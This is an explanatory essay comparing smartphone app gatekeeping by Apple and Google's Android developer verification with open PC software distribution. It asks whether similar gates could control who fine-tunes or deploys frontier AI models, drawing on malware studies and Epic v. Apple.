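# Phone-style gatekeeping and PC-style open distribution as models for controlling who can fine-tune or deploy frontier AI

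## PC software, phone software and the question about AI models

Phone makers have much more control than PC makers over the software that runs on their machines. Anyone can write a program for a Windows or Linux PC and give or sell it to anyone else without involving the company that built the PC. This is called open distribution. Most iPhone software reaches users through Apple's App Store, after Apple has approved it. A manufacturer's gate is the set of technical and contractual checks that a device or operating system maker uses to decide which software may run, and the gatekeeper is the party that operates the gate and sets its rules.

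Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, face a similar decision, as do the governments that oversee them. They must decide who may put such a model into a product and who may retrain it for a purpose its developer did not choose. Phones offer one pattern for doing this and PCs another. Neither pattern was designed as a policy for AI, and accident played a large part in both.

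### Software for personal computers

In the 1950s most organizations with a computer wrote their own programs or got them free from the manufacturer. IBM gave software away to help sell its machines, according to the Computer History Museum's *Software Becomes a Product*, and members of SHARE, a club of IBM users founded in 1955, traded programs among themselves. IBM had no need to forbid outside software, because few firms could sell what IBM gave away. After rivals objected and the US Justice Department brought an antitrust suit, IBM "unbundled" many of its programs in 1969, selling them separately from the hardware, and it became possible for a company to survive by selling software.

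Most of the firms that later wrote software for personal computers came from outside the established software industry. *Development and Structure of the International Software Industry, 1950-1990* (Campbell-Kelly, 1995) traces many of them to hobby programming and games, and describes thousands of two- or three-person start-ups in the late 1970s. The best known early success was VisiCalc, a spreadsheet that ran only on the Apple II for its first year. Some customers walked into shops to buy VisiCalc and then asked for a machine to run it on. Apple had not arranged this. *How to stop it* (Rule) quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's remark that Apple noticed the jump in Apple II sales before it knew VisiCalc was on the market.

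IBM's own personal computer, launched in 1981, settled the pattern. IBM wanted a product within a year, and its manager William Lowe recalled in ITPro's *The true story behind the IBM Personal Computer* that this meant an open architecture and "non-IBM software". The Computer History Museum's *The IBM PC* says that IBM also published details of the design, which helped other companies build compatible machines. The IBM PC and its imitators soon held about nine-tenths of the market, by Campbell-Kelly's account, and each IBM-compatible machine came with Microsoft's operating system, MS-DOS. A program written for MS-DOS could therefore run on computers from many makers, and no single maker was in a position to vet it.

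Reaching customers was still hard under open distribution. Campbell-Kelly cites a 1983 estimate that 35,000 products were competing for the 200 places on a typical computer store's shelves. Lotus reportedly spent $2.5 million launching the spreadsheet that displaced VisiCalc. But these obstacles were commercial, and people could still share and run a program that no shop would stock.

### Software for phones

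The first gatekeepers for phone software in the United States were the carriers, the companies that run the mobile networks. Wu (2007) reports in *Wireless Net Neutrality* that carriers sold 90 to 95 percent of the country's cell phones, so phone makers and software developers both needed their goodwill. For most of its phones, Verizon Wireless first qualified the developer, then required rigorous testing of every application, and then considered each one for approval and a possible contract. One developer Wu quotes said that starting a text-message service meant paying $1,500 or more a month in fees, then waiting weeks or months for carriers that could refuse for any reason or none. Wu was arguing for rules to open the networks and relied on complaints from developers, several of them anonymous, so his account probably shows the carriers at their worst. His comparison with the PC is still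 fair, because PC developers didn't need permission from a carrier or from the operating system's owner.

Apple took over much of the carriers' role, but only after trying to do without native applications from other companies, meaning programs written for the phone's operating system and installed on the phone. The iPhone went on sale in June 2007 without support for them. Apple's *iPhone to Support Third-Party Web 2.0 Applications* (2007) offered developers web applications instead, and said that this would keep the phone "secure and reliable". Programmers wrote native applications anyway, at the risk of "bricking" their phones, or leaving them unusable. *Steve Jobs* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2007) describes weeks of cat and mouse between them and Apple.

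That October Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, changed course and promised developers a kit of programming tools by February. In his open letter, reproduced in TidBITS's *Steve Jobs’s iPhone SDK Letter* (2007), he attributed the delay to two aims he called "diametrically opposed", opening the phone to developers and protecting its users from malicious programs. He also praised Nokia for starting to require every application on some phones to carry a digital signature traceable to a known developer.

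Apple announced its terms in March 2008. Outside applications "must be approved by Apple" (Apple, 2008) and would be available only through the App Store. Developers paid $99 a year and kept 70 percent of sales, while Apple paid for hosting and card processing. The store opened in July. After the first weekend it offered more than 800 applications, and users had downloaded 10 million copies in three days, according to Apple's *iPhone App Store Downloads Top 10 Million in First Weekend* (2008). Apple was reporting on its own launch, and many of the downloads were free. Even so, the store had clearly attracted developers. Apple's approval was as compulsory as Verizon's, but developers presumably came because Apple published its price and offered access to every iPhone user at once.

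Android began closer to the PC. The thirty-four companies that announced it in November 2007 promised an open-source license that would let phone makers and carriers adapt the system (Open Handset Alliance, *Industry Leaders Announce Open Platform for Mobile Devices*). Google called Android's official store a "market" because it wanted developers to have an "open and unobstructed environment" (Google, *Android Market*, August 2008). Its launch notice set a single registration fee of $25, after which developers could publish "without further validation or approval" (Google, *Android Market*, October 2008).

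Google has since moved some way toward Apple's position. On September 30, 2026, it began requiring developers to verify their identities in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The rule covers applications from participating stores as well as Google's own store, and it becomes global in January 2027. *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that people will still be able to sideload (install from outside the official store) applications from unverified developers after several extra steps and a 24-hour wait. Apple in 2008 wanted to approve each program, whereas Android's new rule mainly establishes who wrote it, so phone-style gatekeeping can be quite strict or fairly loose.

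### Weights, training and fine-tuning

An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very large collection of numbers, its weights, together with a comparatively short program that computes with them. The weights hold what the model has learned. For a language model, training starts with weights that are close to random. The computer has the model predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and works out for each weight how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

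new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the error, w is the weight and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this update over an enormous amount of text, which for a frontier model requires a data center full of specialized chips.

Running the finished model is a separate operation that takes much less computation. The computer uses the weights to calculate a fragment of the answer to a request, adds that fragment to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The weights stay the same throughout, so instructions typed into a chat window can steer an answer but don't change the model.

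Fine-tuning is further training that alters a finished model's behavior by changing its weights or adding to them. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, which takes a great deal of memory and produces a new set of weights as large as the original. Training an adapter takes less memory because it adds a small set of extra weights and keeps the original ones fixed. Suppose one layer of the model contains a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers. A common type of adapter leaves W unchanged and trains two narrow tables, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so that the model computes with W + BA. Together, B and A contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent of the number in W. Some adapters are small enough to send by email, but an adapter does nothing without the model it belongs to.

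In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a simple test, such as checking whether code runs. Ordinary fine-tuning instead trains the model to copy example answers. Developers can apply reinforcement learning to all the weights or only to an adapter.

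Where a model's weights are stored matters as much as how they were produced. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and customers use it over the network. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, with enough computing power, run or fine-tune it without going back to the developer.

Several companies usually stand between a model and the person who uses it. The AI developer trains the model. A cloud provider owns the machines that run it and may also sell access to it. An application developer builds a product around the model, adding its own instructions and tools, and the user sees only that product. One company can fill more than one of these roles, and each company has a contract with the next. Phone software passed through a similar chain of carriers, phone makers and developers, and control over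 it moved from one of these groups to another within about a year.

### Four things that "access" can mean

Access to a model covers at least four acts, though people speak of it as one permission. The simplest is using the model, which means sending it requests and receiving answers. Building on it means putting the model inside a product for other people, which usually requires a commercial agreement. Changing it means fine-tuning. Holding a copy means having the weights on machines one controls.

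Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code, shows how a company can have more control over an AI model than its customers do. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, now belongs to SpaceX. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere built its main coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Open weights let a company in Anysphere's place hold the model, run it, train it further and sell the result. A Cursor subscription lets a programmer use Composer 2 but does not include the weights or a right to retrain them.

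If Anysphere had built on a hosted model, its position would have been much closer to that of its own customers. A contract could have let it use the model and sell a product based on it while the weights stayed on someone else's servers. It might also have been allowed to fine-tune the model without holding the weights, because a host can run the training on a customer's data and keep the altered weights. Having the weights does not bring every other permission, either. A license can let people download weights for research but forbid them to sell anything built with them, although it does not technically prevent their computers from running the model.

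Anysphere told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) names two other American companies that use Chinese models. The pressure on Anysphere was political, and any phase-out would be its own decision. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot disable the copies already downloaded, whereas a company that hosts a model can close a customer's account.

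### The question and its three conditions

The question is whether a gatekeeper like the phone maker could decide who may fine-tune or deploy frontier models, or whether such models will spread the way PC software did. Deploying a model means making it available for use, either inside an organization or in a product for others. The answer may well differ between the four acts, and between hosted and open-weight models.

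Phone makers' gates depend on three conditions, and an AI gate would need some version of each.

**Enforceability.** A gate is enforceable if the gatekeeper can stop nearly everyone who lacks its approval from doing what the gate forbids, and can keep doing so with the money and effort it is willing to commit. The programmers who put their own software on the first iPhone were testing whether Apple could do this. Phone makers enforce their gates partly through code signing, which attaches a cryptographic signature to a program so that the phone can check who approved it and whether anyone has altered it. Ordinary PCs and typical servers that run downloaded model weights don't require the manufacturer's approval for the software they run.

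**Developer support.** A gate has developer support if enough developers expect to gain more by working through it than by going around it or taking their work elsewhere. The App Store had this support within its first weekend. According to Wu's evidence, the carriers had done badly at winning it for years, although they had at least as much power to refuse as Apple did.

**User programming.** A gate meets this condition if users cannot use approved tools to create functions that the gatekeeper would reject in a finished product. This differs from enforceability, which fails when someone breaks a phone's protections to install a banned program. A user who writes the same program inside an approved application hasn't broken any protections. The phone maker can limit this danger by approving few applications that let people write and run their own programs. A general-purpose AI model is harder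 to limit in this way, because its users describe what they want in ordinary language and many models can also write the program.

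## The parts of a phone maker's gate

The iPhone's gate has nine main parts, some inside the phone and others in Apple's dealings with developers. Most of them would be easy to get around without the others.

### Checks inside the iPhone

The technical checks depend on digital signatures. To sign a program, Apple runs the file through a hash function, which reduces it to a short fingerprint. It then combines the fingerprint with a secret number, the private key, to produce the signature. A phone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with Apple's private key for that exact file. Changing one character of the program changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. Nobody can feasibly use the public key to make new signatures, so Apple can safely put that key in every phone.

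**A key fixed in hardware.** Apple writes its public key into the phone's main chip during manufacture, along with the small program that runs first when the phone starts. An attacker therefore can't replace Apple's key with their own to make the phone accept software they have signed. Apple can't change that first program either, so any mistake in it lasts for the life of the phone. The key has an effect only when software uses it to check a signature.

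**Verified start-up.** The program in the chip checks Apple's signature on the next program before running it, and that program checks the core of the operating system in the same way. If a check fails, the phone stops and its owner has to restore it from a computer. This blocks an altered operating system. The operating system performs all the later checks, so anyone who could alter it could remove them. Verified start-up alone would not stop a user from installing a malicious app, or an attacker from exploiting a flaw in genuine Apple software once the phone is running.

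**Code signing.** The iPhone runs an app only if its signature traces back to Apple. The phone checks the program piece by piece as it loads, so it also catches tampering after installation. Apple signs App Store apps itself. To test an unfinished app, a developer signs it with a certificate from Apple and attaches a file, also signed by Apple, that lists the phones allowed to run it. This is control of execution, meaning that the phone refuses to run unapproved software even though people can freely copy the app's file. But a valid signature shows only that Apple approved the program and nobody has changed it since, so spyware that fooled Apple would have one too.

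### Checks on the developer and limits on the app

**Registered identity.** To get a certificate for general distribution from Apple, a developer must join its program under a legal name, and an organization must also supply a business registration number. A developer whose app Apple has removed therefore can't easily return under an invented name, and the police know whom to look for. Identity checks do little to stop a first offense or someone who registers with a stolen passport.

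**App review.** Apple's reviewers, helped by automated tools, check each app and each update against published guidelines. They may reject an app for stealing data, crashing, or taking payment in a way Apple forbids. Review is the only part of the gate in which a person considers what the app is for. The reviewers see an app only briefly, though, and it can behave differently later if its developer's server sends it new instructions. This is one reason Apple restricts apps that download code. Review also depends on code signing, because without it a developer could submit a harmless version and distribute a different one.

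An **entitlement** is a signed permission that lets one named app or account use one restricted function. For example, an app needs an entitlement to sound an alarm while the phone is muted. Developers must request it from Apple, which grants it mainly for purposes such as health and public safety. The app's signature covers its entitlements, so a developer can't quietly add one after approval. Entitlements keep most apps from using a sensitive function, but they don't control what an approved developer does with it.

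**The sandbox.** Each app runs inside a sandbox, a set of limits that gives it its own storage and keeps it out of other apps' files and the operating system. The app must ask the user before it reads the contacts or turns on the camera. If reviewers miss a malicious app, the sandbox limits the damage. It can't protect a user who types a bank password into a convincing fake banking app, because the app can collect the password without leaving its sandbox.

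**Revocation.** Apple can remove an app from the store, which ends new downloads but generally leaves existing copies working. It can also revoke a certificate, which stops apps signed with it from running. In January 2019 Apple revoked a certificate meant for Facebook's employee apps because Facebook had used it to give the public a research app that collected their data. Facebook's internal apps stopped working as well. Revocation only happens after someone has discovered a problem, and it doesn't recover data an app has already taken.

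**Contract and anti-circumvention law.** Apple's agreement with developers lets it close an account over conduct that no technical check could detect, such as lying about how an app uses personal data. A US statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, also forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works or supplying tools for doing so. Since 2010 an exemption has let phone owners break the locks on their own phones to run lawfully obtained software, but it doesn't cover those who supply the tools. The statute makes it risky for a company to sell such tools openly. It is much less useful against an anonymous programmer abroad, and a law alone can't make a phone refuse an app.

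### Warnings on Windows and notarization on the Mac

Windows PCs have some of the same parts. Most verify their start-up software, though the owner can usually turn this check off. Windows also generally requires Microsoft's signature on drivers, the programs that operate hardware. For ordinary applications, it warns the user instead of blocking the software.

When a browser saves a program, it labels the file as having come from the internet. When the user opens the file, a Windows feature called SmartScreen compares it with Microsoft's records of known malware and of programs that many people have already run without trouble. If the program is unfamiliar, the user sees a large warning with a "Don't run" button. Clicking "More info" reveals a "Run anyway" button, so SmartScreen can make users hesitate but doesn't stop those who have decided to run the program. Developers can reduce these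 warnings by buying a certificate from a company that checks their identity, but Windows does not require one.

On the Mac, Apple uses notarization, an automated check and signature for software distributed outside its store. The developer joins the same paid program as an iPhone developer, signs the application with a certificate that identifies them, and uploads it to Apple. Apple's computers scan it for malware and signing faults, usually within minutes, and issue a ticket that the developer can attach to the application. The Mac checks for the ticket when somebody first opens the application. If Apple later finds malware, it can cancel the ticket.

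Apple doesn't review notarized programs for usefulness, taste or competition with its own, and developers can sell them from any website without giving Apple a share. Although Apple permits only reviewed apps on most iPhones, its computers by default require only a known developer and a clean scan, and a Mac's owner can override a refusal in the settings.

### Android's developer verification

Android has always required developers to sign their apps, but developers create their own signing keys. The signature shows that an update comes from the same source as the original app, but not who that source is. Google's new scheme links the key to a person or organization.

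According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, a developer must verify their identity and register each app's name and signing key. Developers who distribute widely outside Google's store pay $25, and an organization needs a business number that can take 28 days to obtain. Google says that verification collects no information about what an app contains or does, so it checks only the developer. Google reviews apps for its own store separately.

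The check runs on the phone. *Developer Verification* (Johnson, 2026), written for LineageOS, a free version of Android that people install in place of the one their phone came with, explains how it works. A separate Google app looks up each new app's signing identity in the register, and the operating system relies on that Google app to determine whether to install the new one. The check applies on certified devices, which are those sold with Google's services. F-Droid, a catalog of free and open-source apps, puts these at more than 95 percent of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

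Enforcement of Android developer verification began on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It initially covers only seven stores: Google's own and those of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. Google says apps downloaded directly from websites or from other stores are not yet covered. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the worldwide expansion will start in January 2027 with the same seven stores and reach every other source over several months.

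A user who wants an unregistered app can install it through what Google calls the advanced flow. Forsythe (2026), who directs product management for Android app safety at Google, explains each step and the reason for it in *Android developer verification*.

1. The user turns on developer mode in the phone's settings, which is hard to do by accident.
2. The user confirms that nobody is coaching them.
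3. The user restarts the phone and unlocks it again, which cuts off a caller or anyone watching the screen remotely.
4. The user waits one day, so that a scammer's false urgency has time to wear off.
5. The user confirms the change with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and allows unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

After that, the phone still displays a warning for each unregistered app, with an "Install Anyway" button. Someone who chose seven days must repeat the process or use a computer to update those apps once the period ends. Google made an exception for the Android Debug Bridge, a tool programmers use to install apps from a connected computer. It requires neither registration nor a wait. Companies can also install unregistered apps on the phones they manage.

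Students and hobbyists can instead open a free account without showing government ID and share their apps with a limited number of devices. Google first set the limit at 20 and has since raised it to 50, Pogorelec reports. Each device's user must explicitly authorize the sharing, according to Google's *Register for limited distribution on Android devices*, so a hobbyist can't use the account to publish an app to strangers.

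### The dispute over verification

Google justifies the scheme as a defense against fraud. Its blog post *Android developer verification*, from the early-access stage, describes a common scam in Southeast Asia. A caller tells the victim that their bank account is in danger and talks them through installing a "verification app", including how to dismiss the phone's warnings. The app then reads the codes that the bank sends to the phone, and the scammer empties the account. Google can remove the app, but an anonymous developer can have another one ready almost at once. With an identity requirement, the scammer needs another real or stolen identity for each fresh start.

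Keep Android Open's *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026), an open letter to Google's leaders signed by 54 organizations, including F-Droid and LineageOS, objects mainly that Google is extending its authority to channels it doesn't run. A programmer who offers an app on a personal website would now have to accept Google's terms, pay a fee and upload government identification. The letter says some people may be unable or unwilling to do this, including volunteers, activists in countries where their work is a crime, and developers in countries under sanctions. It also warns that governments could demand the register, that Google could use it to learn what competitors are building, and that one mistaken suspension would shut a developer out of every channel at once. The signatories consider Android's sandbox, warnings, malware scanner and existing app signatures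 sufficient, and want Google to withdraw the requirement.

Keep Android Open also argues on its website that requiring a government ID doesn't make code safer, since malware authors can register too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, similarly asks why Google needs to see a driver's license to judge whether an app is safe. Keep Android Open calls the advanced flow a "trap door" because Google delivers it through its own updatable services and could tighten or close it without releasing a new version of Android.

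LineageOS is less worried. It doesn't include Google's services, so it has no obligation to install the checking app and won't. Johnson takes the fraud argument seriously and repeats Google's claim that sideloading and other internet sources produce over 50 times more malware than Google's store. Johnson also reports critics' fear of a "kill switch" over any app or developer, and thinks fraud can be a real problem while the added control is a convenient side effect. LineageOS still signed the letter. As its exemption shows, people who can replace their phone's operating system can escape the check. Verified start-up is meant to prevent that replacement on an iPhone.

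Google replied early on, in *Let's talk security*, that sideloading "is not going away" and that verified developers may distribute through any channel they like. It offers developers who want to stay anonymous the hobbyist account or distribution to users who have completed the advanced flow. Google presents both options as responses to complaints, so the protests have already won some concessions. These don't seem to have satisfied Android enthusiasts. In an Android news site's reader poll that Keverenge cites, 82 percent called the new sideloading process overkill or said it made Android less open. Those readers probably care about sideloading far more than most phone owners do.

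The critics are right that an ID doesn't show what an app does, but Google's argument is about repeat offenders, and an ID requirement plausibly makes reoffending harder. The campaign's website is wrong to say there is "no opt-out", since the same page lists the steps of the advanced flow. Simons (2026) reported in *Take a look* that phones had begun receiving that flow by the start of September. The critics have a stronger case about Google's power. In its answers, Google explains how it runs the register now but doesn't limit the grounds on which it could later remove a developer.

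Google also points out that registered apps account for over 99 percent of Android installs. That figure counts installs, not developers, and a great many of those installs come from Google's own store. In June, Google's timetable announcement, *Android developer verification* (2026), claimed only that registered apps account for "a large majority" of installs from outside that store. Most users will therefore notice no change, while the burden falls on a small group of developers and their users, the group the letter expresses concern about.

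### One app on four systems

Suppose a nurse in Bangkok writes a medication reminder app as a hobby. She makes versions for Windows, the Mac, Android and the iPhone and puts all four on her website. She has no developer account and hasn't bought a certificate. A colleague wants to install the app.

**Windows.** The colleague downloads the program and opens it. SmartScreen displays a warning that the program is unrecognized. He clicks "More info", sees that the publisher is unknown, and clicks "Run anyway". If the program needs to change system files, he has to give permission once more. This takes about a minute, and Microsoft never learns who the nurse is. On some newer PCs, he would first have to turn off a stricter feature called Smart App Control.

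**Mac.** When he opens the program, a message says Apple could not verify that it is free of malware. The message has no button for going ahead. He has to open the system settings, find the privacy and security page, click "Open Anyway" and enter his password. The program then runs normally. He needs to know these steps or look them up, but he doesn't need anybody's approval.

**Android.** In December 2026 the new rule doesn't yet cover the nurse's website, even in Thailand. The user confirms that he trusts the browser to install apps, and his phone may scan the file before installing it. Once the rule covers direct downloads in 2027, the phone will block the installation. He can then go through the advanced flow and come back the next day, or connect his phone to a computer and install the app with the programmers' tool. The nurse could spare him the wait by opening a hobbyist account and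 sending him an invitation, though that account would be enough only for her ward, not the whole hospital.

**iPhone.** The file from the nurse's website won't install, and no setting changes this. If she has a Mac, she can sign the app with an ordinary Apple account and copy it to his phone by cable after he switches on developer mode, which requires a restart. The free signature lasts seven days, so she would have to repeat this every week. To reach people she doesn't know, she must join Apple's program and submit the app for review. Otherwise she can turn the app into a web page, as Apple told developers to do in 2007.

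On the first three systems, the colleague makes the final decision and the system's maker only decides how much trouble he has to go to, while on the iPhone Apple makes the final decision.

### Four separate demands

"Gated" can refer to four demands. A platform may require developers to make their identity known, so that it can find them again. It may require an automated scan for malware, or a human review of what the program does. It may also require an exclusive channel, so that software can reach users only through its own store.

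| Software and source | Known identity | Automated scan | Human review | Exclusive channel | Can the user override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows program from a website | No | Reputation check | No | No | Yes, in about a minute |
| Mac program from a website | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, in the settings |
| Android app from a website, after the 2027 expansion | Yes | Not a condition of registration | No | No | Yes, after a day |
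| iPhone app in most countries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The four parts can be separated, although phone makers often present them as a package. The Mac has two of them without the others, and Android's new rule adds only an identity requirement for developers of apps from outside Google's store. On iPhones in the European Union, where the law requires Apple to allow other stores, the company still identifies developers, scans their apps and has people do a basic review.

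The demands also differ in what they catch and whom they burden. An identity requirement targets repeat offenders and is hardest on people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Scanning is cheap and quick but mostly finds malware that resembles known malware. Human review can catch a deceptive app that contains no malware, but it also lets the gatekeeper reject apps for commercial reasons. An exclusive channel makes the other demands hard to avoid and lets the gatekeeper charge for entry, but it does not screen anything itself.

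Proposals to gate AI models can differ in the same way. A company that checks its customers' passports before letting them fine-tune a model has imposed an identity requirement, but it may still know nothing about their training data or the product they build.

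## How well gates on phones and other devices hold

No gate on a phone, console or graphics card has stopped everyone it was meant to stop. How far a gate falls short depends on the share of unwanted software it stops, how long a failure lasts before the gatekeeper repairs it, and how much damage happens in the meantime.

For apps, the measures combine in a simple way. Suppose that developers submit N harmful apps and the gate stops a share s of them. Each app that gets through gains r installations a day for t days, and each installation causes an average loss of h. Then:

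total harm = N × (1 − s) × r × t × h

If the gate stops 95 percent of 1,000 harmful apps, 50 get through. If each of those is installed on 100 phones a day for 77 days, together they reach 385,000 phones. The gatekeeper could halve that number by stopping 97.5 percent of the harmful apps, or by removing the ones that get through in half the time. To judge a real gate, we would need to know what share of harmful apps it stops and how long the rest stay available, and the companies that run the gates rarely publish either figure.

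### What Apple and Google count

Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, about 22 percent. Apple cited 443,000 submissions for privacy violations, 371,000 as spam, copies or misleading apps, and 22,000 for hidden features. These add up to less than half of the rejections. A developer can also submit the same app several times, so the 22 percent doesn't measure the share of harmful apps that Apple stopped. That share also depends on how many harmful apps Apple approved by mistake.

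Apple's closest count of its own mistakes is the nearly 59,000 apps it says it removed because they had changed after approval in order to commit fraud, such as a calculator that turned into something else. It doesn't say how long they had been in the store or how many people had installed them. The $2.2 billion covers payments that Apple blocked, including purchases with stolen credit cards, so it mostly measures the kind of work any large payment company has to do. Better evidence that the technical checks work is that Apple prevented 2.9 million attempts in a single month to install or launch apps distributed illicitly outside its store and the other stores it has approved, although it can't easily count the attempts that succeeded.

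Google kept 1.75 million rule-breaking apps out of its Play store in 2025, down from the 2.36 million it reported for 2024. The company thinks its checks are discouraging bad developers. That may be right, but the number would also fall if reviewers missed more such apps.

Google also scans apps on the phone itself, whatever their source. In 2025 these scans found 27 million new malicious apps from outside Play. A related feature blocked 266 million attempts to install apps from browsers, messaging programs and similar sources. The feature blocks apps that ask for permissions fraudsters often abuse, so some of them may have been harmless. Still, Google did this on phones that allow sideloading, so a gatekeeper can stop a lot of software without an exclusive store.

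### Malware from Play and from elsewhere

Google's best-known argument for tighter rules is its comparison of malware from sideloading and from Play. In August 2025, the Android Developers Blog (2025) reported over 50 times more malware from sideloading, a figure that Johnson of LineageOS repeated. Seven months later, Forsythe put it at over 90 times. He doesn't explain how Google calculated the new figure, or whether the increase came from more malware or a different definition of sideloading. "Times more malware" could refer to the number of harmful apps, how often people installed them, or the chance that any one installation is harmful.

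An older figure from Google is easier to interpret because it counts devices. In 2018, 0.08 percent of devices that used only Google Play had a harmful app. The rate was eight times as high, or about 0.64 percent, on devices that also installed apps from elsewhere. More than 99 percent of those devices therefore had no harmful app that Google detected.

In *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020) provide an estimate that doesn't depend on Google. They used records from June to September 2019 covering 12 million Android devices whose owners had installed a security company's app and agreed to share data. They called an app unwanted if at least four antivirus programs flagged it, which includes aggressive advertising as well as malware, and traced which program had installed each app. The last column below is calculated from the two columns of installation shares.

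| Source of the app | Share of all installations | Share of unwanted installations | Share of the source's app files that were unwanted | Risk per installation (Play = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 2.4 |
| Backups and phone transfers | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3 |
| Android's package installer, mostly by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% | 19 |
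| Unexplained software from phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 19 |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% | not calculable |

On the same phones in the same months, installing by hand was about four times as risky as using Play if we count app files, and 19 times as risky if we count installations. Google's figure of 90 could therefore be correct for some unit and still be a poor guide to the risk of one more installation. The other stores also varied widely, with 0.7 percent of files from Amazon's store unwanted, against 11.7 percent from Huawei's. Some of the worst sources were programs that phone makers and carriers had preinstalled.

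People who sideload also differ from people who don't. Some live in countries where Play is missing or doesn't sell paid apps. Others want "modded" apps, which someone other than the developer has altered. *ModZoo* (2024) found these ten times more likely than the originals to be marked as malicious. Kotzias and colleagues suspect that some people who install an app by hand know that antivirus tools class it as unwanted, but want it anyway. If such users couldn't sideload, they would still look for free copies of paid software, and their risk wouldn't drop to that of a typical Play customer. But a fraud victim whom a caller talks into sideloading may have no other reason to leave Play, so blocking the route could prevent the whole loss.

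None of these comparisons separates the effect of the route from the effect of its users' habits. Android's new identity rule might allow a better test. Researchers could compare the change in fraud after the rule took effect in the first four countries with the change over the same period in similar countries where it had not yet taken effect.

Android Authority (2026) objects that Google is addressing the wrong problem, since Play itself exposes millions of users to malware. The 2019 data support both sides. Play had one of the lowest rates of unwanted apps, but because nearly everyone used it, it also delivered two-thirds of all unwanted installations, which a stricter rule for sideloading would not prevent.

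### Harmful apps that pass review

How long a store takes to remove a harmful app is harder to measure from outside, since only the store knows when it removed the app. *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2021) estimated it using data from 11.7 million devices that ran the same security company's app between January 2019 and February 2020. If one phone installed a harmful app from Play in March and another installed the same file from Play in May, the app must have been available from at least March to May. By this method, harmful apps lasted an average of 77 days on Play and 34 days on other stores.

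Both figures are lower bounds, because an app can stay in a store after the last installation the researchers saw. The gap between them may be partly due to the method, since Play has far more users and the sample was more likely to catch a late installation there. Shen and colleagues suggest other reasons, including that Google may give developers time to remove an offending advertising component. By the end of the study, Play had apparently removed 91 percent of the 81,000 harmful files they had traced to it.

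Removing a harmful app from the store didn't remove it from phones that already had it. On Android, a security app can warn the user but can't delete another app by itself, and harmful apps stayed on phones for an average of 20 to 24 days after detection. When users switched phones, Samsung's transfer tool copied about 14,000 harmful apps onto 35,500 new phones, where they lasted another 93 days on average.

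There is less independent evidence about the iPhone. *Beyond App Markets* (2024) examined illicit apps that sellers promoted on the messaging service Telegram. Of 517 iPhone apps, 12 were in Apple's store disguised as innocent apps, including a pornographic app with a harmless icon and description. All 12 were no longer there by the time the researchers wrote. Apple's review seems to keep most apps of this kind out of the store, although the sample contains only openly advertised apps.

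Reviewers have done worse with apps that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. *TTP Report* (2026), from the American watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, identified 55 such apps on Play and 47 in Apple's store in January 2026, although both stores ban them. An analytics firm put their combined downloads at 705 million and their revenue at $117 million. Many of those downloads were probably for ordinary photo editing, so the download total overstates the abuse. Apple and Google each removed more than two dozen apps after the watchdog and the broadcaster CNBC contacted them. The group's follow-up, the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, led Apple to remove 15 more and Google seven.

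These apps were in plain view, and the companies acted when outsiders complained. One likely reason the stores failed to catch them is that the harm depends on what the user asks for. A reviewer who tries a face-swapping app on a holiday photo sees nothing harmful. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 such apps from the two stores by hand and found that 109 could make nonconsensual nudes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception.

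### What the judge found in Epic v. Apple

These studies treat each store's defenses as a whole. A court in California had to examine Apple's one by one when Epic Games, the maker of the game *Fortnite*, sued over the App Store. On September 10, 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected most of Epic's competition claims, but her findings on security partly supported each side.

The judge first considered malware. Epic's expert, James Mickens, pointed out that malware scans, signature checks and the sandbox work the same wherever an app comes from, so app review is the only protection that depends on the store. He concluded that the exclusive store added little security. The judge accepted his technical description but not his conclusion, because the sandbox leaves many decisions to users, who can be fooled. For example, a fake dating app can get permission to access someone's photos and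 then hold them for ransom. Epic didn't explain how an operating system would prevent this.

Human review helps here because a reviewer can check that an app is what its description claims and ask why a tic-tac-toe game needs the camera. The judge found that Apple's exclusive distribution improved protection against malware, mainly by making such tricks harder. She found the benefit even clearer for privacy, fraud and offensive content, where a computer often can't tell what is acceptable. For example, nudity may be appropriate in a medical app.

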